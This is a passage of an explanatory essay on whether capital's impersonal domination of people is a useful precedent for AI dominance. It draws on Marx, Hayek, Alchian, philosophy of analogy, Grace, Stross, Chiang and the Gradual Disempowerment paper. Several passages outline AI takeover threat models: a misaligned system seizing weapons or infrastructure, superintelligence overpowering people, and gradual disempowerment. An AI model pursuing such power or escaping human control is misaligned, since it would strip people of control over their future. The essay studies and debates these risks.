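# Where the comparison between the power of capital and the power of AI breaks down

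## What it means to say that capital or AI dominates people

Capital is wealth that its owners invest to gain more wealth, together with the social relations that make people serve this expansion. Since the nineteenth century, its critics have described it as something people made that came to rule them, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat it as a precedent for what advanced AI might do. In the sense both claims need, dominating people means having lasting power to set the terms on which they live, including what work they can get, what they must do to eat, and which choices they have. A landlord who sets out to control a village dominates it, but debts that nobody planned as a means of control also dominate the village if its people cannot get out of them.

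Economists often define "capital" more narrowly, and under these definitions it makes little sense to say that capital dominates people. Carissimo and Korecki (2024) collect several of them in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*. In the neoclassical synthesis, the blend of theories behind many textbooks, capital means durable produced goods that can be used in further production. For Friedrich Hayek, of the Austrian School, it meant the total stock of non-permanent factors of production. A spindle is capital under the textbook definition, but it does not dominate anyone. The claim that capital dominates people is about a process, and the classic description of it comes from Karl Marx.

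### Money that returns as more money

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx contrasts two kinds of exchange. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the money, which Marx writes as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity). The exchange ends there because the peasant wanted the clothes. A merchant instead buys goods in order to sell them for money. This would be pointless if he ended with the sum he started with, so the full formula is M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. A manufacturer does the same, but with production between buying and selling. *Capital Volume II* divides the manufacturer's circuit into three stages: the owner buys labour and materials, uses them to make something worth more than what went into it, and sells the result.

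Marx's example of a cotton spinner shows a small round of this kind. The owner pays 3 shillings for a day's labour, and in twelve hours the spinner turns 20 lb of cotton into yarn. The cotton costs 20 shillings and the wear on the spindle costs 4, so the owner spends 27 shillings in total. The yarn sells for 30 shillings, at one and a half shillings a pound.

Marx argues that the extra 3 shillings come from the spinner. It takes six hours' labour to produce what the spinner needs to live for a day, and the wage covers that, but the spinner works for twelve. If the work had stopped after six hours, the owner would have spent 15 shillings and got 15 back. This explanation rests on a theory of value that economists have attacked since the 1890s. In the Cleveland Review of Books' *Inhuman Intelligence*, the political theorist Jordan Ecker calls the problem of connecting Marx's values with actual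 prices notorious. The circuit does not depend on how that dispute is settled. Someone who thinks profit is a reward for patience or risk can still agree that the owner spent 27 shillings in order to get 30 back, and did get 30 back.

If the owner now spends the 30 shillings on wine, they stop being capital, but if he spends them on cotton and labour again, the process starts over with a larger sum. A person can have enough clothes, but sums of money differ only in size, so any reason he had for turning 27 shillings into 30 is also a reason for turning 30 into more. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits.

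### Why a contented owner has to keep going

Owners' motives vary, and one might be satisfied with 30 shillings, but Marx argues that competition forces each capitalist to keep expanding his capital just to preserve it.

A mill owner who reinvests his profits in faster spindles can sell yarn more cheaply. A competitor who has spent his profits at home still has the old costs, but he has to sell at the new price. His margin shrinks, and after enough rounds of this he closes or sells the mill. The owners who remain are the ones who reinvested, whatever they felt about it. Competition selects what is profitable and removes what is not, without anyone planning the result. This is why Marx can say that a passion for wealth is a personal quirk in a miser, but in a capitalist it is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is only one of the wheels.

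The compulsion Marx describes affects what a firm does with its profits, but it leaves the owner some room for private tastes. He retells an account of the Manchester manufacturers, who at first lived plainly but had taken to luxury by the late eighteenth century, and he adds that some display became a business necessity because it helped an owner get credit. The compulsion also depends on there being rivals who can undercut the owner. An owner with a legal monopoly, or in a trade where nobody has found a cheaper method, can leave the business unchanged for a long time. Although Marx calls the compulsion a law, it is safer to treat it as a pressure that is severe in some industries and periods and weak in others.

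Even if capital only puts pressure on people, it shows what power without a ruler can mean. Marx quotes two French proverbs that contrast land with money, "No land without its lord" and "Money has no master." A tenant knows whose power he is under. A spinner dismissed in a bad year can name the mill's owner, but the owner can reply, often truthfully, that he had no choice at the current price of yarn.

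Wages show the same thing on a larger scale. In his chapter *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, Marx argues that when wages rise far enough to cut into profits, owners invest less, demand for labour falls, and wages drop back to a level at which investment pays again. This limit need not be low, since Marx allows that wages can keep rising as long as they do not interfere with accumulation, but no owner decided where it should be.

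Marx described this as people being ruled by their own product. The 3 shillings that the spinner's work added go towards the next purchase of cotton and labour, so the spinner's next job depends on his own past work, which now belongs to somebody else. Just as people in religion are ruled by what their own brains have made, Marx writes, in capitalist production man is "governed by the products of his own hand." The comparison does not require capital to think. When Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified," the consciousness is the capitalist's. Carissimo and Korecki remark that Marx's language is highly anthropomorphic and that the agency he grants to capital may be metaphorical. The claim about dominance holds without the metaphor, because it rests on competition and on who owns the product.

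### Corporation, market, capital, capitalism

Writers who discuss the power of capital often confuse four different things. A company that owns a spinning mill is a corporation, a single legal organisation with its own directors, accounts and name. The cotton exchange where it buys its raw material is a market, an arrangement in which people trade at prices. Markets can exist with very little capital in them. Capital as a whole is all the invested wealth of a society, in mills, banks, shops and railways, together with the relations between owners and workers that keep it expanding. Marx called the sum of the individual capitals in a country the "total social capital." Capitalism is the surrounding social order, including property law, the wage contract, the state that enforces both, and the habits of people who have grown up with them.

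Even in careful work, it is easy to slip from describing economic agents to describing an economic system. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), by the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares machine-learning systems with "economic entities (such as corporations)." The table that sets out their argument uses the heading "Economic Systems," but the first row beneath it describes economic agents that seek to optimise a reward. A corporation can seek a profit, but it is much less obvious that an economic system seeks anything.

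The difference between a single firm and capital as a whole matters most for whether people can escape. Workers can leave one mill for a better one, and each mill's owners have to take that into account. But people who must sell their labour to live cannot leave capital as a whole, because leaving one employer means finding another. Marx argues that the variety of employers hides this dependence. Some individuals do escape, because they save enough to set up on their own or have land or a pension, but workers cannot all do so together while production still runs on hired labour. The fact that no firm can hold its workers therefore does not show that capital has no hold on them.

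### Three meanings of AI dominance

The phrase "AI dominance" is at least as loose. One meaning is that a single AI system is in command. Ecker describes this fear as misalignment, the worry that a human invention will come to pursue ends that are not human. People who fear this imagine such a system hacking weapons, destroying the world economy's digital infrastructure or releasing an engineered pandemic. To rule in this sense, a machine must have aims of some kind and enough power to get its way against human opposition and any rival machine.

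AI could also dominate people through many systems with none in command. Each does a job that some firm, ministry or household wanted done. Step by step, economies, states and cultures stop needing people, who lose the influence that came with being needed. This is called gradual disempowerment. It requires only that replacing people keeps benefiting whoever replaces them, so it can happen without a seizure of power or a power-seeking system.

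A few people could also rule with AI as their instrument. A government or a small group of owners might use it for work that once required thousands of soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse to cooperate.

These meanings need different evidence. Proof that AI systems have no stable aims of their own would be strong evidence against domination by a single system in command, but not against domination by a dictator with obedient machines, since the dictator might well prefer machines without aims. The meanings also differ in how closely they resemble the power of capital. Crowding out by many systems is the closest, because competition among the users of AI would play the same role as competition among the mills, while a single machine in command is more like the lord in the proverb.

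Ecker's essay begins with the fear of a machine that has a mind of its own, and replies that people already live under an alien intelligence, capital. This changes the subject, because the power the essay attributes to capital is exercised through prices and competition, and nobody holds it. That resembles many AI systems crowding people out much more than it resembles a single machine in command. One of these outcomes could still lead to another, for instance if a small group ruled through AI and then lost control of it.

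### How an argument from analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as a kind of similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. In an argument from analogy, we go further and infer that AI may come to dominate people because capital, which resembles AI in certain known respects, came to dominate them. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, and the premises give it some support at best.

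In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the usual way to lay out an argument by analogy. Shared features are the positive analogy, differing features are the negative analogy, and features not yet known to be shared or different are the neutral analogy. The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* illustrates them with a scale model of an aeroplane. The ratio of wing to tail is the same in both, so it belongs to the positive analogy. The model is made of wood and the aeroplane is not, so the material belongs to the negative analogy. Engineers test the model in a wind tunnel to learn about the neutral analogy.

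The positive analogy between capital and AI includes the fact that people made both. On LaCroix and Bengio's list, it also includes the pursuit of some reward under constraints, at least for economic agents. The negative analogy includes the fact that capital consists largely of relations between people, while an AI system is software running on computers. Whether AI will gain lasting power over people is unsettled, so it belongs to the neutral analogy.

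Counting similarities and subtracting differences does not settle whether the comparison between capital and AI holds, because either can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as," applied to swans, has all the same logical properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. But the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups gives no reason to infer that congruent line segments do.

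As a safeguard, Hesse required a causal link, within the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. She also ruled out any analogy in which the new case was known to lack an essential property of the familiar one. For example, physicists had modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so the analogy became unacceptable by her standard once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

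The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the word "essential" because what counts as essential should vary with the argument. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests, correctly, that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The inference is good even though rectangles and boxes differ in ways that anyone would call essential. The philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 model allows for this by requiring the person making the argument to say exactly what produces the feature in question in the familiar case. Only then can a critic look for a "critical disanalogy," a difference in something that the explanation relied on.

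A difference between capital and AI therefore matters to an argument only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. For example, capital has so far needed human workers. Suppose someone argues that people will keep some bargaining power under AI because they kept some under capital. Workers had that power largely because owners needed them, so the argument is seriously weakened if AI does not need them. But the difference does not affect an argument that people can, without anyone intending it, come under the power of something they made, because that conclusion does not depend on capital's need for workers.

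The test also shows what is missing from a comparison that lists only likenesses. LaCroix and Bengio openly say they have not listed any differences between machines and economies. They conclude only that looser, more implicit rules may govern firms better than explicit ones, because implicit specification has worked better in machine learning. Such a modest conclusion needs less support, but it still fails if one of the unlisted differences affects something it depends on.

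A single precedent such as capital is better suited to showing that an idea about AI deserves investigation than to showing that it is likely. A critical difference between capital and AI removes a reason for believing the analogy's conclusion, but does not show that the conclusion is false. For example, even if the history of capital turns out to be no evidence that people could bring AI under political control, they might still be able to do so.

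## Three conclusions drawn from comparing AI with capital

Writers who compare AI with capital draw different conclusions. Some find the comparison reassuring, because people have lived with capital for centuries and survived. Others take capital's history as a warning. Still others think that many people who say they fear AI really fear capital. Most of these writers discuss corporations, markets or bureaucracies, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to capital as a whole instead of to corporations.

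### Reassurance: people already live with such systems

An internet joke depicts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a tentacled monster wearing a human mask. The monster is a shoggoth, one of the artificial servants that rebel against their makers in a 1931 novel by H. P. Lovecraft. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi accept the picture but argue that people have already lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy.

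All of these systems condense more knowledge than any one person could hold. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) gives the example of a car battery company, which needs to know what lithium costs but not how anyone mines it, because the price sums up what many other people know. A government office does something similar when it sorts people into categories, as does a large model when it condenses the written record. None of these systems has intentions, but people can still suffer badly under them, for example by losing their jobs when prices change.

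Shalizi had made the historical part of the case in a 2010 essay, which Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter. Some technologists were predicting a Singularity, a moment when machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to foresee. Shalizi answered that it had already happened, in the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand, choosing "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. Marx's account of how capital expands is similar.

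The argument can be set out like this:

1. Markets and bureaucracies are vast, impersonal systems that no individual fully understands, and they have no intentions.
2. People have lived with them for about two centuries. The systems have not risen up and replaced anyone, and people have found ways to limit the harm they do.
3. Large models are another system of this kind.
4. So people should expect large models to bring the sorts of benefits and harms that markets and bureaucracies brought, and should not expect a revolt of the machines.

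The point about limiting harm comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Libel law curbed some of the damage that print could do, and deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission did the same for markets. People inside and outside the industries had to push for these protections over long periods, and the protections worked unevenly and needed continual revision.

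The argument addresses one particular fear, that a machine will turn on people for reasons of its own, but it is still not very comforting. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how dealers in nineteenth-century Chicago graded grain so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor loads to move them into a better-paying grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how. A far worse example is Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell says machine learning will not overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have.

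Even as an answer to that fear, it has a gap, because whatever kept corporations within bounds may be missing from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), discusses people who infer that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation, and calls this error "precedented therefore harmless."

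A reader called Seth, commenting on Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, points to dependence on people as a possible omission. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies would cease to exist if humanity did, but the AI that pessimists fear would carry on without us. Another commenter replies that Farrell and Shalizi have not overlooked this, since the point of their metaphor is to deny that AI is independent of people. That seems right, but it means the argument rests on premise 3, which the history of markets cannot establish.

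Farrell and Shalizi defend premise 3 in *AI as Social Technology* by calling it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Farrell and colleagues are more guarded about the future. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day revise its picture of the world and set new goals, as people do. Their reassurance therefore applies only to large models.

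The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Farrell's essay, writes that many AI systems may turn out no worse than an exasperating motor-vehicle office, but nobody can be confident that none will be worse than the Dutch East India Company or the Soviet bureaucracy. This doubt remains even if premise 3 is true, because knowing what kind of thing a system is does not tell us how much damage it can do. AI would also add to the inhuman organisations we already have without replacing any of them.

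### An argument that would also condemn corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the precedent to test an argument, without making a forecast from it. The "x-risk" in her title is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of something comparably final. She first sets out the usual case for it, which in shortened form runs:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to pursue goals.
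2. Those goals are likely to be so far from human ones that achieving them would leave a future about as bad as an empty universe.
3. Enough such systems could take control of the future from people, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.
4. So the future is very likely to be bad.

Grace then repeats the case with "corporations" in place of AI. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A company that aims only to raise its revenue may be useful for a time, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society. It can also do things far beyond the ability of any individual. Grace thinks the few details that do not carry over, such as the references to machine-learning training, do not matter to the argument. The conclusion would be that corporations will probably ruin the human future. Companies do cause serious problems, but people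 generally do not see them as an existential threat, so the original argument must be missing something.

Grace anticipates the answers that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that corporations may not be clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She replies that the case for AI catastrophe then has to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She does not claim to have shown that AI is safe. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

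Defenders of the original case have tried to fill gaps in the argument. They point out that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It has relatively few members, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate, so its abilities cannot grow as far as those of AI systems. They also reject Grace's starting point of an AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They argue that people will keep building stronger systems, partly because of competition, until some could overpower everyone. For example, once one party in an election uses a powerful AI to place its advertisements, the other party needs a more powerful one to win.

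The point about numbers holds for a single company, since even one with two million employees would employ only about one person in four thousand. But it fails for capital as a whole, which draws in most of humanity through wages, rents, debts and purchases. Capital also doesn't have to defeat humanity to dominate it. If Grace had written "capital" instead of "corporations," this part of the reply would not have applied to her argument.

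The point about coordination still holds after the change, and is even stronger. Companies compete with one another, so capital as a whole is less able than any single company to carry out a plan against people. Capital also still works largely through human beings, whose abilities do not increase sharply from year to year.

Replacing companies with capital would also weaken Grace's argument. It is doubtful that capital pursues goals the way a company does, so premise 1 fits it badly. Marx would also have rejected her description of the present, in which people and their organisations keep the problems under control. He thought capital had already taken away much of people's control, though the result is nothing like an empty universe. If he is right, capital is a precedent for losing control but not for extinction.

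Another reason not to rely too heavily on the good that companies have done is that pursuing a measure such as profit can serve people well up to a point and badly beyond it. A company that is moderately good at persuasion has to sell things that people more or less want. If it could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, it could make the same profit without doing so, and its past usefulness would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the future.

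### Warning: corporations as slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a 2017 talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross uses corporations to make a forecast. He calls them "very old, very slow" AIs and dates their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844, when a British law let people register a company for a fee. Corporations are legal persons with goals, and they can replace any of their human parts, including the chief executive. Stross asks what we can learn from their history about the AI now under development.

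Stross's answer starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose single, unchangeable goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up trying to turn all the metal in the solar system into them. Every company has an overt goal, such as making electric cars or beer, but Stross argues that they all share an implicit goal of generating revenue. A company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Most of the time, companies earn their revenue by doing what they claim to do, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless.

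Stross's main example is the car industry. Mass motoring needs petrol stations, pipelines and access to oil, and it does better where the law favours drivers and cities sprawl. So car companies pay lobbyists and, when they can get away with it, bribes. He recalls that Britain closed many of its branch railway lines in the 1960s, just as road building and car sales were surging, under a transport minister who made a fortune from shares in motorway construction. He adds that the car industry resembles a paperclip maximiser only when considered together with oil, road construction and insurance. Together, he says, these industries kill around one and a quarter million people a year. A set of industries that feed one another's growth, with nobody in charge of the whole, is much closer to capital than to a corporation.

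His argument comes to this:

1. A corporation is an artificial system that must bring in revenue to survive, whatever its stated purpose.
2. For that reason, corporations have reshaped laws, cities and governments, often at great cost to people.
3. AI systems are artificial systems of a similar sort.
4. So AI systems will probably reshape people's surroundings too, in the service of goals other than the ones on the label.

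The argument does not depend on machines having minds. Stross dismisses the Singularity as a religion in disguise, and thinks the AI that people are actually building resembles human intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

Arbital's article also criticizes this kind of argument, especially when it is reduced to the slogan that corporations are superintelligences. It mentions two errors. The first is the noncentral fallacy, which treats an untypical member of a category as if it had the features of typical ones. Arbital holds that corporations lack much of the speed and unity that make superintelligence alarming. The second is "reference class tennis," in which each side keeps proposing a different set of precedents and neither can show that its own is the right one. The whole debate involves some reference class tennis. Farrell and Shalizi choose markets and bureaucracies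 and conclude that we should stop expecting a revolt, while Stross chooses corporations from the same few centuries and finds a warning.

One way to end the exchange is to ask, as Hesse's standard requires, what caused the behaviour in the familiar case. Stross's answer is that companies without revenue do not survive. An AI model does not itself face that pressure, but the company that runs it does. His precedent is therefore better evidence about what companies will do with AI than about what AI would do if it acted for itself.

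### Warning: institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base their warning on what has gone right. Economies and states have served people tolerably well, and they argue that AI could remove the reason. They make six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want, but nothing about them guarantees this.
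2. People keep the systems that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may be better at collecting the rewards, and so make the outcomes worse.
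5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can aggravate failures in the rest.
6. If they drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest to people who can pay, and most people can pay because somebody pays them to work. The arrangement depends on the drinker being useful to someone, even though it looks considerate. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to let them have a say.

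This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on close human supervision will lose ground to rivals that let AI decide faster, as mill owners with old spindles lost ground to those with new ones. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules for people but face few such rules for AI. Workers have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to take over, which makes the machine more necessary when it arrives. People might try to resist through politics, but companies that gain from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence politics too. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, because the designers' own institutions would be pushing in the wrong direction.

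They distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. If people received all of the income at the start, and the economy then grew twentyfold while their total income doubled, they would receive a tenth of the income, and most production would serve purposes other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains that people depend on might fall into neglect. If land and energy became five times as expensive, a doubled income would buy less than half as much of them as before.

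Rising living standards would therefore be evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment, which might be hard to notice in a boom. Relative disempowerment is also less obviously a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the economy's resources towards goals it chose. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might reply that most of us already have little say over the economy and are still much better off than our ancestors, who had more direct control over much smaller resources. This disagreement is partly about values, so no forecast would settle it.

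A more factual objection is that institutions will continue to need people. *AI as Social Technology* makes this argument about bureaucracy, using the example of the Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era US agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Farrell and Shalizi argue that optimisation offers no objective way to weigh such goals against each other, and that officials settle the trade-offs through continual adjustment up, down and across the organisation. They add that statistical models, which developers tune for good average performance, handle unusual cases badly, whereas a human official can use an odd case to rethink the rule.

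If they are right, replacing officials with AI would make government worse in some respects, but governments might still do it. A ministry can keep deciding hard trade-offs even if it decides them badly, and governments may adopt an inferior replacement because it is cheap or obedient. The third of Kulveit and colleagues' claims also requires only that institutions rely less on people, which they could do while keeping some human staff for difficult cases.

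A deeper disagreement is over what the history of reform shows. Farrell and his co-authors point to deposit insurance and financial regulation as proof that people can temper a powerful impersonal system if they work at it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such efforts succeeded at least partly because economies and states needed the people behind them. If that is the main reason, the record of reform is reassuring only while those people are still needed. It gives more reason for hope if votes and laws have force even when voters are not economically useful.

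### Fear of AI as misplaced fear of capital

Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) groups Stross with Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, as people who see corporations as slow AIs, but Chiang uses the idea differently. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could be brilliant yet lack insight, his word for the ability to ask whether its course of action is a good idea. Then he realised that we already live among machines that lack insight, namely corporations.

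He concedes that corporations "don't operate autonomously" and that the people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight. His complaint is that capitalism does not reward them for using it, and teaches them to let the market decide what is good. The AI in the stories also has no off switch and recognises no authority above it, which Chiang compares with technology companies that had grown up almost without regulation. His argument can be reconstructed as follows:

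1. The AI in catastrophe stories seeks unlimited growth, lacks insight and escapes all outside control.
2. Technology companies already behave like this, and some of the people who tell the stories run such companies.
3. So the stories are best explained as unconscious portraits of the storytellers' own businesses.
4. So the stories are no sign of a real threat from AI, and we should worry about the companies instead.

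Chiang considers the possibility that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct, but he sets it aside and does not accuse anyone of lying. This is partly because Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about AI, even though he would have had good reason to spread such fear.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agrees that corporations and future AI may be alike, since both pursue a goal relentlessly and can know what people value without having any incentive to act on it. But he denies that this likeness is evidence against the danger from AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argues, but that doesn't mean fusion power will never exist. He also thinks such resemblances are easy to find, and parodies the search for them by suggesting that Einstein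 thought of black holes because superstar physicists suck up their universities' resources.

Alexander also criticises the step from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3. In his experience, amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children may decide that she secretly hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that he really is abusing them. Alexander disputes where the fear came from as well. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the original theory, and scientists such as Stephen Hawking supported it before technology billionaires took it up. But even a correct explanation of why people hold a belief would not show that the belief is false. For example, Hollywood celebrities often speak about global warming, but bad behaviour in Hollywood has no bearing on whether the climate is warming.

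The mathematician Olle Häggström agreed in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018), calling it a non sequitur to conclude that only capitalism is dangerous because it exists today and superintelligent AI does not. Arbital likewise calls it derailing to bring up corporations as "the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely, because this changes the subject.

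Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the essay. One, komponisto, says that Chiang was writing about capitalism all along, and arguing that it is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. On this reading, Chiang never reaches the fourth step, and he uses the resemblance only to describe capitalism to people who already find the AI stories frightening. Insisting that AI is dangerous would then be a strange reply, since he could agree.

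This reading fits most of the essay, including its ending, where Chiang asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. It doesn't fit his claims that the fears, though genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that we "don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division." One of his separate reasons for these claims is that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, which had just taught itself to play Go better than anyone, were of no use for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs in a stranger's kitchen. Another is that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form, from a benevolent genie to a mathematician absorbed in theorems.

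These grounds are about AI itself, so Alexander's complaint about resemblances does not apply to them, but they are weak. The first described the technology in 2017 and could stop being true as the technology improved. The second works against Chiang, as another of Alexander's readers noticed, because we have no reason to assume that most forms of superintelligence would be safe to live with if it might take any of a billion forms.

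Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a response to Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay, gives a Marxist version of the diagnosis. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge listed four routes to a Singularity. Two enhanced human beings, and another had computer networks waking up together with their users. Only the remaining one, in which the machines themselves wake up, became the standard story. Compact argues that this happened because life under capitalism accustoms people to seeing their own work as an independent force that controls them. This might well explain why that story spread and the others did not, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

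Chiang later put his view in a form that is harder to dismiss, telling Ezra Klein in 2021 that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. Klein recalls the remark in The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes Chiang at greater length, showing that he meant fears about how capitalism will use technology against us. In his view, the danger is real but comes from the people and companies that own the machines, as when an employer harms workers by using AI to dismiss or monitor them. This leaves the danger of a machine that nobody controls largely unaddressed.

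## How capital and corporations decide without a single mind

When profits change, investors move money out of one trade and into another. A whole society's wealth can shift this way within a few years without anyone deciding where it should go. How this happens partly determines whether capital is a useful precedent for a machine with plans of its own.

### What happens when tin runs short

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) traces a tin shortage through the economy. A mine may have closed, or somebody may have found a new use for the metal, but buyers only need to know that the price has gone up. A canner uses less tin, and some of his customers switch to other materials. Those materials become scarcer, so the people who use them look for substitutes. Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people economise on tin without being ordered to, when perhaps only a handful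 know the cause. He wrote that they act as one market because their "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap."

The price of tin also moves investment. Suppose that canneries and glass-jar factories both earn 8 per cent a year. Then tin becomes more expensive, and the canneries' return falls to 5 per cent. An owner with profits to reinvest puts them into glass. A cannery owner may find a way to use thinner metal, or may carry on as before and earn less, and the canneries with the highest costs eventually close. After some years, some of the society's capital has shifted from cans to glass. Each owner looked at his own accounts, and nobody had to work out how much glass the society needed.

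The total can shift even if no owner reacts. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the traffic pattern changes although no traveller has changed route.

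Alchian's economic example is a rise in wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the mills in a town employ 100 people each, and the other half make the same amount of yarn with 50 each. Every owner tells a researcher that higher wages will not change how many people he employs. If the wage rise then bankrupts the mills with 100 workers, average employment per surviving mill is 50, down from 75 across all the mills before, even though every owner told the truth.

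*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how little intelligence a market needs by replacing the human traders in an auction with programs that made bids and offers at random. A budget rule stopped the programs from paying more than the goods were worth to them or selling below cost. With that rule alone, the auctions achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade. But an auction is much simpler than an economy in which people build factories to last thirty years, so the result doesn't show that investors could do without intelligence.

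The foresight in a market belongs to individual traders, who use it for their own benefit. A trader who expects a tin mine to close next year buys tin now, and the price rises before the shortage begins. He has no reason to ask whether his purchase is good for capital as a whole, and it is nobody else's job to ask. Central bankers and others study the whole economy, but they don't choose where investors put their money.

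This limits what competition can find. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always moving up, it can reach the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it may have to go down first. Similarly, capital as a whole gets through a period of losses to a larger gain only if some investor foresees the gain and can afford the losses.

Long survival also does not prove that a firm had foresight. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

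### What a corporation can and cannot do

A corporation can plan because the people inside it can. Its managers may see that a mine is likely to close, invest in another and accept two years of losses to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether the firm itself is an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts Christian List, who holds that a suitably organised firm, court or state is an agent, with Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act. On either view, the firm plans through people and inherits many of their limits.

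Arbital compares these limits task by task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on different parts of the problem at once. A game of Go can't be divided up like that. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to beat the world Go champion in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but the rest of the staff could not have made that player much stronger, and the champion would have won.

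Arbital's other example is Kasparov versus the World, a 1999 internet chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, faced more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote, and won after 62 moves. The crowd gave him a very hard game. Much of its strength came from Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who gathered everyone's analysis in one place and recommended moves. The crowd followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, so a lot of its thinking went through her.

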